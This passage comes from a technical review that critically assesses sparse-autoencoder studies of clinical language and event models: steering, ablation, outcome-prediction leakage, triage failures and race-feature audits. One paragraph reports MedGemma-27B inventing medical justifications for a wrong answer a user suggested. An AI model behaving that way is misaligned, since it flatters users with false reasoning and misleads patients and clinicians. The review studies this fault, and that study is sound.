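| Final output, scaled by 5 | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 | 2.5 times |

In three conditions the INR features had 1.8 to 3.1 times the average effect of the random features, and in the fourth the two effects had opposite signs. The effect of the INR features was within the range of the random features' effects in all four conditions.

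The ratios make the result look better than it is. The largest, 3.1, is for a change in the wrong direction, since removing the high-INR features strengthened the effect of warfarin on INR. The researchers say the layer-6 delta condition was the one that went against their prediction, but its change of −0.010 has the sign they predicted.

The −0.140 in the last row is also hard to attribute to the INR features. If the unaltered effect was close to 0.052, the intervention reduced it by more than twice its size, and the average random set would have eliminated it too. At that strength, the intervention probably damages the model's predictions of INR in general.

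The researchers blame the unclear result on reconstruction noise and on having too few random sets. The noise can explain only the first row, because the other three used the delta construction. The number of random sets is a more serious problem. The usual p-value for this kind of comparison is

p = (1 + number of random sets with an effect at least as extreme) / (1 + number of random sets)

With 10 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or 0.09, and with 20 it is 1/21, or 0.048. Correcting for four conditions lowers the significance threshold to 0.0125, which takes at least 79 random sets to reach. The experiment could hardly have produced a significant result, however strongly the model relied on the INR features.

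A positive result would have been a negative change larger than those from at least 79 random sets, but no larger than the warfarin effect itself. The random features should match the INR features in how often and how strongly they are active, because removing a feature that is rarely active in these patients has little effect. Removing the INR features should leave other drug effects, such as the rise in glucose after steroids, intact. The result should also hold with retrained dictionaries, because few of FlatASCEND's features recur in them. A further test would be to ablate feature 60, which responds to warfarin itself.

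### Ablation and clamping in ICD coding

The effects in an ICD-coding model were much larger. Wu and colleagues ablated features at the last layer of their medical language model, just before it assigns codes to a note. They used attention weights to find the tokens that mattered most for a code, then removed the dictionary features on those tokens. They measured the drop in probability for the most likely code and the total change, up or down, across all other codes. A precise ablation should greatly lower the probability of the most likely code while changing the others little.

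| What they removed from the highlighted tokens | Drop for the top code | Total change for other codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features from an L1 autoencoder | 0.837 | 2.568 | 0.326 |
| Features from SPINE, an autoencoder with another sparsity penalty | 0.862 | 2.703 | 0.319 |
| Principal components | 0.834 | 2.628 | 0.318 |
| The whole token | 0.834 | 2.640 | 0.316 |
| Features from an encoder with random weights | 0.845 | 387.901 | 0.002 |

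The researchers conclude that their method is the most precise, and the ratios support this. However, the L1 autoencoder's ratio is only slightly higher than the ratio for deleting the whole token (0.326 versus 0.316). Most of the precision comes from using attention to choose the right tokens. When the researchers ablated L1 features on all tokens instead, the total change for other codes rose from 2.6 to 183.5.

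They also clamped features, setting one at a time to a strength of 50 on an input of only padding tokens, which carry no content, and counted the codes whose probability rose by at least 0.5. SPINE features could switch on 3,681 codes this way, and so could features from the random encoder. The number of codes switched on therefore doesn't indicate whether a dictionary is meaningful.

A second measure did separate them. The researchers took uninformative words such as "and" that attention had highlighted for some code, and checked whether clamping the features active on that word raised the same code. This worked for 89% of words with SPINE, 55% with the L1 autoencoder and 26% with the random encoder. This is good evidence that many SPINE features push the model towards the right codes, although clamping features to a strength of 50 on an empty note is far from any input the model receives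 in practice.

For event models, the evidence comes from *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, which found that patching had measurable effects between pairs of source and target features. These effects don't by themselves show that a patient's predicted risk depends on either feature.

### Steering eleven models towards an organ system

In the largest steering study of clinical concepts, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether their ICD chapter directions influence a model's answers. Eleven models read discharge summaries and chose one of 17 lettered chapters for each. The researchers added the direction of the correct chapter to the hidden state at the last token and measured the change in the probability of the correct letter. They tried every layer and strengths from −100 to 100, picked the best combination on half of the notes, and reported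 its effect on the other half.

They designed four controls, each changing one part of the procedure:

- Shuffled labels. They rebuilt the directions after assigning chapters to notes at random, to check whether the procedure itself produces useful directions.
- Wrong chapter. They added the direction of a different chapter, to check whether any push towards clinical content helps.
- Random directions of the same length, to measure the effect of simply disturbing the model.
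- The output direction of the correct letter. A model turns its last hidden state into probabilities using one direction per token, so a chapter direction that resembled the one for "H" could raise that letter without any clinical meaning.

The table gives the change in the probability of the correct letter, before and after subtracting the effect of random directions.

| Model | Layer | Strength | Probability without steering | Change | Change minus random |
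|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23 | 30 | 0.376 | +0.069 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 19 | 10 | 0.465 | +0.052 | +0.033 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 32 | 3 | 0.422 | +0.069 | +0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 | 30 | 0.581 | +0.041 | +0.057 |
| II-Medical-8B | 24 | 100 | 0.111 | +0.078 | +0.064 |
| Gemma-3-4B, pretrained | 8 | 100 | 0.099 | +0.006 | +0.041 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 8 | 100 | 0.443 | +0.015 | +0.011 |
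| MedGemma-4B | 6 | 100 | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B, pretrained | 5 | 100 | 0.321 | +0.002 | +0.033 |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | 2 | 100 | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma-27B | 11 | 100 | 0.496 | +0.019 | +0.025 |

The researchers conclude that all eleven models use the concepts. The five Qwen results support this well, but several of the Gemma results don't. For both versions of Gemma-3-27B, the confidence interval includes zero. In MedGemma-4B, random directions helped slightly more than the chapter direction, which the researchers attribute to using a dictionary borrowed from the parent model. The pretrained Gemma-3-27B has +0.033 in the last column, but only because random directions lowered its probability by 0.032. This is weaker evidence than an improvement from the chapter direction would be.

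The Gemma models may have received too little steering, since the best strength in all six was the largest one tried. The natural difference between chapters has a typical length of 667 in the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B and 18 in Qwen3-8B-Base, at the layers where the researchers later steered them. A strength of 100 is therefore small in the Gemma model and very large in the Qwen model.

On Qwen3-8B-Base, the chapter directions were almost at right angles to the output directions of the letters (average cosine 0.003), and adding a letter's output direction did not reproduce the gain. This rules out the most obvious shortcut, that the chapter directions work by directly promoting a letter. The paper reports no figures for the shuffled-label and wrong-chapter controls on this task.

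Directions built from the autoencoder steered better than the plain difference of means. The best gain on Qwen3-8B-Base was 0.038 with the autoencoder direction and 0.003 with the plain one. On II-Medical-8B, the gains were 0.073 and 0.049. The two directions differ only by the part of the hidden states that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so that part seems to interfere with steering. This result comes from only three models.

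### The most readable layer is not the most influential

The chapters were almost equally readable at every layer, but steering worked only at some layers. In the five Qwen models, the best layer for steering was 60% to 85% of the way through the network and was never the layer where the chapters were easiest to read. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the probability of the correct letter varied by 0.283 across the steering strengths at one layer and by 0.022 at another where the chapter was just as readable.

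A probe succeeds if the information is present anywhere in the hidden state, but steering succeeds only if later layers use the steered direction to compute the answer and enough of the computation is still to come. A researcher who uses a probe to choose where to intervene may therefore pick a layer where steering has no effect and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that steering works best where the model turns its internal result into an answer. The Gemma models don't fit this account, since their best layers for steering are all in the first quarter of the network. But the dictionaries for these models broke down numerically in the later layers, so steering there may not have been tested fairly.

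II-Medical-8B, which gave the same letter for nearly every note, fits the explanation best. In a separate run, steering raised the probability of the correct letter from 0.062 to 0.135, while steering in random directions raised it by 0.016. The steered model is still a poor classifier, since guessing among 17 letters gives 0.059.

### Written diagnoses

Choosing a letter is an artificial task, so the researchers also had three models write free-text diagnoses for 1,624 notes. They steered at every generated token and scaled the strength to each model's natural difference between chapters. The steered models named the correct chapter 1.1 to 2.3 more times per hundred notes.

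| Model | Extra correct diagnoses per hundred | Diagnoses that changed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.1 | 74 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 2.3 | 136 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 1.2 | 118 | 0.080 |

These net gains include some losses. For Qwen3-8B-Base, a gain of 1.1% on 1,624 notes is 18 notes. The p-value is consistent with a test that counts the diagnoses that changed between right and wrong. If that is the test used, steering corrected about 46 diagnoses and made about 28 correct ones wrong. Random directions didn't help, and directions for the wrong chapter made the diagnoses worse.

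Counting the changed answers also helps check whether an intervention had any effect. At an earlier, weaker setting on the Gemma model, steering changed 13 diagnoses and a random direction changed 12. Without those counts, the result would have looked like evidence that the model doesn't use the chapter direction.

The steering used each note's correct chapter, which a hospital wouldn't know. The researchers justify this as a stand-in for knowing the department, since patients on a cardiology ward are likely to have heart disease. But the prompt can also state the department. In the lettered task, telling ten of the models that they were specialists in the right field raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points. The tasks differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but the study doesn't show that steering works better than putting this information in the prompt.

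### Do clinicians prefer answers with stronger activations?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then tested whether the strength of a chapter direction predicts which answers clinicians prefer. They took musculoskeletal cases from HealthBench, a public benchmark of health conversations, and had Qwen3.5-27B answer each one three times: with no assigned role, as a specialist in the right field, and as a specialist in another field. For each answer they computed

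score = average over tokens of (projection on the musculoskeletal direction − average projection on all 17 directions)

Before collecting any ratings, they predicted that clinicians would prefer the higher-scoring answer in every pair. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student compared the answers without knowing which role had produced them. After three exclusions, 38 cases remained. Both raters judged three pairs per case, for a total of 228 judgements, of which 34 were ties.

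| Pairs included | Judgements without ties | Agreement with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 194 | 55.7% |
| Half with the larger score differences | 97 | 66.0% |
| Quarter with the largest score differences | 50 | 76.0% |

The overall agreement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The 76% agreement on the largest differences is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.0003 suggests, because that calculation treats the 50 judgements as independent. Many of them are two raters' views of the same pair, or different pairs from the same case. The two raters agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.43). The researchers also don't list splitting pairs by the size of the difference among their planned analyses. In the half with smaller differences, the prediction was right only 45% of the time.

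The wrong-specialist role probably explains much of the agreement. When Qwen answered as a haematologist, it brought blood diseases into questions about knees. The raters disliked those answers, which would also have lower musculoskeletal scores. When both answers came from sensible prompts (the right specialist or no role), agreement was 48.4%. The score may therefore detect answers that drift off the subject, which would be useful, but counting orthopaedic words might detect them too. The study also doesn't show that the model uses the direction, since nobody changed the model's activations.

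### Triage: information that doesn't reach the answer

Two studies from 2026 looked inside language models that make mistakes in triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard such as an overdose. The model flagged 65 of the 144. A probe on its hidden states separated hazardous messages from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982.

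The gap between the probe and the model is smaller than it looks. The researchers subtract the model's detection rate of 45% from the probe's AUC of 98%, but these measure different things. A more lenient reading of the model's answers raised its detection rate to 73%. The probe's task may also have been easy, because physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while real patients wrote 188 of the 256 harmless messages. A probe that only recognised physician-written text would reach an AUC of 83%.

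The researchers then tried to make the model act on the information. They counted how many of the 79 missed hazards it now caught, and how many of the 65 previously caught hazards it now missed.

| Intervention | Hazards gained (of 79) | Hazards lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping 20 hazard features at layer 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Clamping 20 random features | 0 | 0 |
| Direction from missed to caught hazards, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
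| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Direction from missed to caught hazards, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |

The zeros for the autoencoder are suspicious, because reconstruction error alone should have altered a few answers. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But as they describe the method, they replaced the hidden state at layer 14 with a reconstruction, which was the only input to later layers. The change was probably too small to matter, or the intervention didn't take effect. The dictionary was also weak, with 16,384 features trained on only 62,662 tokens and about 1,455 active on each token. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the model uses hazard features.

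The last row is more promising, but the researchers tested the direction on the same 144 cases they used to calculate it. They also don't report how it affects the harmless messages, so it may make the model more likely to treat any message as dangerous.

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, tested how answer format affects triage. They gave two Gemma models and one Qwen model 60 cases and asked for either a letter from A to D or free text. The smaller Gemma model was right in 55.0% of cases with letters and 71.7% with free text, while the other two did better with letters.

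The medical features they had identified were active while the model read the case and completely inactive at the token where it chose the letter. To estimate what the active features contributed to a letter ℓ, they multiplied each feature's strength by the match between its direction and the letter's output direction:

contribution = z_i (d_i · u_ℓ)

Features that peaked on the answer instructions accounted for 93.2% and 91.9% of the total in the two Gemma models, and the medical features accounted for none of it. The formula counts only a feature's direct effect at the last token, so these results don't show that formatting decided the answer. Medical features can act indirectly if attention carries what they represent from the case to the last token, but the formula would still give them a contribution of zero. The model also chooses its answer at the end of the instructions, so features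 active at that token are likely to peak on the instructions.

The researchers make no causal claim from these percentages, and their interventions don't support one. Ablating the three features most aligned with the letter format changed none of the 60 answers in the smaller Gemma model, and steering against the format changed two. But both interventions were weak. The ablation removed about 0.4% of the hidden state's length on an average token, and the strongest steering about 7%.

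Changing the prompt gave a clearer result. When the researchers reassigned the four options to different letters in all 23 other possible ways, the smaller Gemma model's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its free-text level. They could therefore show, without looking inside the model, that the original assignment of letters to options had lowered its accuracy.

### Prompt wording, wrong hints and differences between models

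Interventions have had more success against a narrower fault, in which a model changes its answer when someone rewords the question. *PSF-Med* (2026) describes a feature that tracks how a question is phrased, found at layer 17 of a model that answers yes/no questions about medical images. Removing the feature's contribution restored 45% of the lost margin between "yes" and "no" on average and fully reversed 15% of the changed answers. Holding the feature at a fixed strength made changed answers 31% less frequent but lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The model evidently uses this feature, but most of the changed answers have other causes as well.

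Faults with no single source are harder to fix. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) studied cases where a user suggests a wrong answer and MedGemma-27B invents medical reasons to support it. They found that this bias is spread widely across the model and takes different forms, so removing one feature is unlikely to fix it.

An intervention that works in one model can also fail in another. Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) compared the features of MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-70B. In MedGemma, strong activations mostly encoded which word was present, and weak ones its meaning in context. A researcher who ablates only a feature's strongest activations in MedGemma may therefore remove the word's identity but leave its clinical meaning in place. OpenBioLLM spread information evenly over strong and weak activations. According to Sainsbury and colleagues' summary, the same kind of intervention on a retrieval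 task helped MedGemma and harmed OpenBioLLM. Modi and colleagues recommend that hospitals validate safety separately for each architecture.

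## Predicting patient outcomes from features

Even a feature that the model never uses may predict patient outcomes. Researchers test how well features predict outcomes by training a classifier on the feature strengths and comparing it with classifiers trained on simpler inputs. The comparison matters more than the score, because many things in a hospital record predict death. A dictionary is worth training if its features predict better than the simpler inputs, or nearly as well in a form clinicians can read.

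### One list of numbers per patient

Each patient either dies or survives, but every token in the patient's record has its own feature strengths. Sainsbury and colleagues therefore ran each record through FlatASCEND, encoded the hidden state of every token at layer 6, and averaged each feature's strength over all the tokens, which gives 3,072 numbers per patient. They averaged the 384 entries of the dense representation in the same way. As a baseline that doesn't use FlatASCEND, they took normalised counts of each type of token. They then trained a logistic regression on each of the three inputs, with a penalty on large weights, and compared the AUCs.

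The sparse and dense inputs are closely related. If z̄ is a patient's list of average feature strengths and W_dec is the table of feature directions, the average reconstructed hidden state is W_dec z̄ plus a constant. A linear classifier with weights w on the reconstruction gives the same scores as a linear classifier on the sparse features with weights W_decᵀw:

w · (W_dec z̄) = (W_decᵀ w) · z̄

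With enough patients to learn the right weights, a classifier on the sparse features should lose only the information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. It can also gain some accuracy because the encoder discards weak activations on each token before averaging, which a linear classifier on averaged hidden states can't do.

### Outcome leakage

On complete records, the sparse features predicted death better than the other two inputs in every data set.

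| Data set, complete records | Sparse features | Dense representation | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| eICU | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| INSPECT (outpatients) | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |

The nearly perfect AUC of 0.997 is possible because a complete record runs up to the patient's death. Outcome leakage occurs when the input contains events that already reveal the outcome. Sainsbury and colleagues give comfort-care orders, withdrawal of treatment and the laboratory patterns of dying patients as examples. FlatASCEND's vocabulary has no token for comfort care, so the leakage in this model must come from laboratory results, drugs and other tokens.

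The most direct leak would be the marker that closes the record of a patient who died. The researchers removed this marker from the token counts, but they don't mention removing it from the sparse and dense inputs, which they averaged over all positions. If the average included the marker's hidden state, the classifier's input contained the outcome it was meant to predict. That would help explain why the sparse features reached 0.998 on eICU and the token counts 0.855. The gap isn't proof of a leak, because hidden states also contain the order and timing of events, which the counts lack.

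Leakage may favour sparse features, as a simple example shows. Suppose each record has 100 tokens, and hidden states along some direction have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 across tokens. In patients who died, the last token leaks the outcome and has a value of 10, which raises the record's average by 0.1. Record averages already have a standard deviation of about 0.1 (1/√100), so a classifier using the average along this direction has an AUC of only 0.76. A sparse feature that is zero whenever the value is below 5 has an average of 0.1 in patients who died and 0 in everyone else, so its AUC is 1.

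Sparse features preserve a single striking event that averaging would obscure, and in a complete record that event may be the patient's death.

The sparse features' AUC on complete INSPECT records rose from 0.929 with 16 features active per token (K = 16) to 0.960 with 128. The researchers interpret this as evidence that sparse decomposition amplifies information about discrete events. With leaky records and only 53 deaths, it could equally mean that a larger K makes the leak easier to detect.

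### Stopping the record early

To prevent leakage, Sainsbury and colleagues cut each record off at a fixed time and used later events only to determine whether the patient died. For intensive care patients, they kept the first 48 hours. Outpatients who die usually do so months or years after a visit, so for INSPECT they kept one year of records and predicted death within three years.

| Data set and window | Sparse features | Dense representation | Token counts |
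|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| INSPECT, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The sparse features lost their advantage, and on MIMIC-IV and INSPECT they did worse than token counts, which require neither a language model nor a dictionary. The dense representation had the highest AUC in all three data sets, although its lead over token counts on INSPECT was tiny.

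The MIMIC-IV gap of 0.078 is surprisingly large given that the layer-6 dictionary explains 89.5% of the variance. Either the unexplained 10.5% matters a lot for predicting death, or training didn't find good weights for the classifier's 3,072 inputs. A classifier trained on the averaged reconstructions, which have only 384 entries, would help distinguish these explanations.

The other two gaps are less certain. On eICU, the confidence intervals almost coincide (0.843 to 0.903 for sparse features and 0.857 to 0.903 for the dense representation). The INSPECT comparison includes only 41 deaths, so each AUC could easily be off by 0.08 in either direction. Shorter outpatient windows are even less informative, with about 20 deaths in one year and about three in 48 hours.

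A 48-hour limit may not remove all leakage either. If a patient dies 30 hours after admission, the first 48 hours contain the whole record, and the researchers don't describe excluding such patients. A fair test would include only patients who were still in hospital at the cut-off. Diagnosis codes pose a similar problem because coders assign them after the patient leaves, so a diagnosis token placed early in the record may hold information that nobody had at the time.

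Plain averaging also seems to lose information. A small network, trained on the frozen FlatASCEND model, learned how much weight to give each token. It reached an AUC of 0.868 on INSPECT for the same window, compared with 0.800 for the averaged dense representation. The two figures come from different groups of patients, so the comparison is only approximate.

### Length of stay and lost magnitudes

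Sainsbury and colleagues predicted length of stay with a linear regression and measured the result with R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average stay for everyone, and a negative value is worse than that. The dense representation had a higher R² than the sparse features on all four data sets, by about 0.03 on MIMIC-IV and eICU, by 0.54 on INSPECT, and by 0.91 on a private set of diabetes records.

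The researchers suggest that TopK selection keeps large activations, which tend to represent discrete events, and discards the small ones that encode magnitudes. Suppose a direction for elapsed time has a strength of 0.3 on every token of one patient's short stay and 0.6 on every token of another patient's long stay, while the 16 features that TopK keeps all have strengths above 1. The dense averages differ between the two patients, but after TopK selection the elapsed-time feature is zero for both.

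If this were the whole explanation, keeping more features per token should help. On INSPECT it made the predictions worse:

| Features active per token | R² with sparse features | R² with the dense representation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.133 | 0.673 |
| 64 | 0.069 | 0.673 |
| 128 | −0.152 | 0.673 |

Sainsbury and colleagues conclude that sparse decomposition itself favours events over magnitudes, but overfitting is a simpler explanation. A larger K improves the reconstruction, so the sparse features should contain more of the information in the hidden state. However, a larger K also makes more of the 3,072 averages non-zero, which gives the regression more ways to fit chance patterns in the training patients. A negative R² on new patients is a typical result of overfitting.

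These length-of-stay results also come from complete records, in which the times between events add up to the length of the stay. FlatASCEND receives those times as input, so the dense representation may be better mainly at keeping a quantity it was already given. The researchers report no length-of-stay results for the first 48 hours, when a hospital might want the prediction.

### Single features and frozen classifiers on clinical notes

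A clinician would find one feature easier to check than a classifier with thousands of weights. In the organ-system study by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the best single features had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.92 in the Qwen models and between 0.70 and 0.90 in the Gemma models, while nearly all the full probes had AUCs of at least 0.90. A single feature can come close to a full probe, but a feature at 0.80 misranks a pair of notes about twice as often as a probe at 0.90.

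However, a discharge summary already describes organ systems. Death depends on many findings together, so a single feature will probably predict it less well. Sainsbury and colleagues ranked FlatASCEND's features as predictors of death with a Cox regression, which relates a measurement to the rate of death over time, but they don't give an AUC for the strongest one, feature 2187.

Mu and Chen compared classifiers that use MIMIC-IV notes to predict death within 30 days of discharge. One was a linear classifier on frozen sparse features. Another, Self-Regul, was a linear classifier on frozen, averaged hidden states from which they had subtracted the features they judged to be documentation artefacts. The table, which gives results for TopK dictionaries, compares both with models whose upper layers they fine-tuned for the task.

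| Model and layer | Fine-tuned model | Frozen sparse features | Frozen hidden states (Self-Regul) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.8320 | 0.8265 | 0.8353 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.8246 | 0.7965 | 0.8351 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.8666 | 0.8151 | 0.8436 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.8556 | 0.7782 | 0.8502 |

The sparse features come close to the fine-tuned model only for ClinicalBERT at layer 11. Part of the gap elsewhere comes from fine-tuning, which lets the model adapt to the task. Self-Regul is a fairer comparison because its model is also frozen, and it beat the sparse features in all four rows, by 0.009 to 0.072. The two classifiers also combined tokens differently. Mu and Chen summed the sparse features over each note, so longer notes tend to have larger values, and a classifier could partly be using note length.

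With Matryoshka dictionaries, the sparse-feature classifier did worse in three of the four settings and marginally better in the fourth. These results agree with the 48-hour results from FlatASCEND, although one model processes notes and the other processes coded events.

### Evidence from general language models

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes/no classification tasks on the general models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on up to 128 features, choosing those whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared this with five methods that used the dense representation, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

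To avoid picking winners after the fact, one study simulated a practitioner who tries every method, chooses the one with the best AUC on validation data, and then measures it on test data. It compared the practitioner's results with and without sparse probes as an option. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding sparse probes lowered the average test AUC slightly. They also didn't help with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. When some labels were wrong, sparse probes did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

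They also showed how a weak baseline can create an apparent advantage. When both methods used only the last token of a text, sparse probes did better on 2.2% of the tasks. When the sparse probes used each feature's highest strength over all tokens, but the dense probes still used only the last token, the share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the researchers added a dense probe that learns which tokens to weight.

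Sparse probes also often performed worse when the text changed. A feature for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

Other researchers have reported that sparse classifiers beat dense ones. In a survey that tried to reconcile such results, Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline matters but may not explain every disagreement, because the studies also differ in model, data and feature selection. By their criteria, a strong claim about prediction needs a test on different data, a check of whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, and checks for leakage and confounding. FlatASCEND's time windows are a check for leakage, and the sparse features had no advantage when the windows were used.

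### From an AUC to an alarm

A feature with a good AUC can still make a poor alarm, because most patients survive. Mu and Chen's data contain about 1,830 deaths among 49,832 hospital stays, or 3.7%. Suppose an alarm goes off when a feature exceeds some strength, with a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of the patients who die) and a specificity of 80% (it stays silent for 80% of those who survive). It would correctly flag about 1,460 deaths but also raise about 9,600 false alarms, so only about 13% of its alarms would be correct.

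- Correct alarms: 0.80 × 1,830 = 1,464
- False alarms: 0.20 × 48,002 = about 9,600
- Share of alarms that are correct: 1,464 / 11,064 = about 13%

The hospital would flag 22% of its patients, and about seven of every eight flagged patients would survive the month. A score with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would also be better than any fine-tuned model in the table above. Its AUC would be about 0.88 if its values followed a bell curve in both groups. At the same sensitivity, specificity would need to be about 97% for half of the alarms to be correct.

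The same alarm is more or less reliable depending on how common death is:

| Patients | Deaths | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FlatASCEND's MIMIC-IV admissions | 2.6% | 10% |
| eICU stays | 5.3% | 18% |
| MIMIC-III intensive-care episodes used by Yeo and colleagues | 14.1% | 40% |

Whether 13% is good enough depends on what the alarm leads to. The alarm may justify a follow-up phone call, since flagged patients are 3.6 times as likely to die as the average patient, but it is a poor basis for starting a conversation about end-of-life care. Mu and Chen describe their system as a research tool, not one a hospital could deploy.

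A doctor who sees a predicted risk also needs that risk to be accurate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for death and 0 for survival, so lower is better. Predicting the average risk of 3.6% for every patient in Mu and Chen's test set would give a Brier score of about 0.035. Their fine-tuned models scored between 0.082 and 0.191, and the classifiers on frozen sparse features between 0.081 and 0.279. All of these models score worse than the constant prediction, even though they rank patients far better. Mu and Chen weighted deaths about 27 times as heavily as survivals in training, which pushes predicted risks up. Rescaling the predictions on unweighted data could correct much of this without changing the AUC.

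### Other hospitals and later years

Sainsbury and colleagues' eICU results come from hospitals outside FlatASCEND's training data, but the researchers trained the dictionary and the classifiers on eICU data. The AUC of 0.871 therefore measures whether the model's hidden states are still informative at other hospitals. It doesn't show whether a feature found in Boston, or a risk score built from it, would work on another hospital's patients. Still, the dense representation beat token counts by 0.053, which is notable given how badly the model predicted the next event in eICU records.

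The tests over time all use data from the Boston hospital. When Yeo and colleagues applied their MIMIC-III model to patients admitted from 2014 onwards, its AUC for predicting death was 0.864, compared with 0.861 on the original data. They chose 2014 so that no patient or period appeared in both sets. This result is for the underlying model, since their dictionary is used only to explain its predictions.

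Mu and Chen tested in the opposite direction, training on MIMIC-IV and testing on 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III. The AUC fell from 0.8320 to 0.8260 for one fine-tuned ClinicalBERT and from 0.8666 to 0.8484 for one fine-tuned Clinical-Longformer. The test is easier than it looks because both databases cover 2008 to 2012, the researchers don't describe removing patients who appear in both, and ClinicalBERT had already been pretrained on the MIMIC-III notes. Mu and Chen report no results on the MIMIC-III notes for classifiers trained on frozen sparse features.

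The strictest test of features at another hospital used scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. Holland and colleagues fitted their prediction models at one site and applied them unchanged to new patients there and at a second site, where adding ten features per outcome improved on published markers. They didn't include a model using the dense representations in that comparison. They also tested features individually, and 64.8% of the associations for the ten best features per outcome held up in these new patients, compared with 41.2% for the ten best published markers.

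An association that holds up can still be weak. The median odds ratio for those ten features was 1.31, which means that the odds of the disease rise by 31% for each standard deviation of the feature. If a feature's values follow a bell curve, its AUC is approximately

AUC = Φ(ln(odds ratio) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An odds ratio of 1.31 then gives an AUC of about 0.58. Sparse features are zero for many patients, so this is only a rough guide.

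Effects also shrink between hospitals. The feature for a cirrhotic liver predicted later liver cancer with an odds ratio of 2.45 at the first hospital, 1.73 at the second and 1.64 at the third. By the same formula, its AUC falls from about 0.74 at the first to 0.64 at the third. An alarm threshold or predicted risk from the first hospital would therefore be wrong at the third, although the association is highly significant at both. For liver transplantation, the feature's adjusted odds ratio was above 2 at the first two hospitals and 0.99 at the third. Transplants depend on local surgeons and waiting lists as well as on the patient's liver, so a feature may describe the disease correctly at every hospital but predict the outcome at only some.

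## Finding and suppressing race and documentation features

Researchers also use dictionaries to audit models. They look for information that a model should not rely on and, if possible, remove its influence. The most detailed clinical audits concern race in general language models and documentation habits in models that predict death.

### A feature for race

Ahsan and Wallace looked for race features in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They used MIMIC-III discharge summaries, one per patient, from adults who had reported their race as Black or white. They encoded the hidden states of a middle layer with Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 features and kept each feature's highest strength on any token of a summary. They then predicted race from these values using logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which set most weights to zero.

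In both models, the feature with the largest weight responded to the term "African-American". That feature alone predicted a patient's race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the researchers consider predicting race harder than searching for a word.

Explicit mentions of race could still explain much of the single-feature result. If a feature responded to such mentions in a share p of Black patients' summaries and to nothing else, its AUC would be 0.5 + p/2. If the sample had equal numbers of Black and white patients, p could be at most 8.6% and the AUC at most 0.54. But if Black patients were a tenth of the sample and doctors mentioned race only for them, p could be 43% and the AUC 0.72. Most MIMIC patients are white, and the researchers don't describe balancing the groups.

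Some of the passages that activated the feature most strongly mentioned Black identity or conditions more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy. Others were about cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. A feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had similar activations, so the pattern isn't specific to Gemma.

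### Steering towards a Black patient

To find out whether the feature affects the model's answers, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models 500 short accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. They strengthened the race feature r while the model read and answered:

z′_r = z_r + α z_max

Here z_max is the strongest activation of any feature on that input, and α sets the strength of the intervention. The table shows the change in the share of "Yes" answers, with a feature for white patients as a comparison.

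| Model | Black feature | White feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters | +0.51 | −0.01 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion parameters | +0.80 | +0.09 |

An increase of 0.51 means that the answer changed from "No" to "Yes" for about half of the patients. The researchers passed the full reconstruction to later layers, which adds noise, but steering with the white feature added noise in the same way and barely changed the answers. The comparison is imperfect because the white feature came from later layers. The candidates in the middle layers responded to "white blood cell" as well as to white people.

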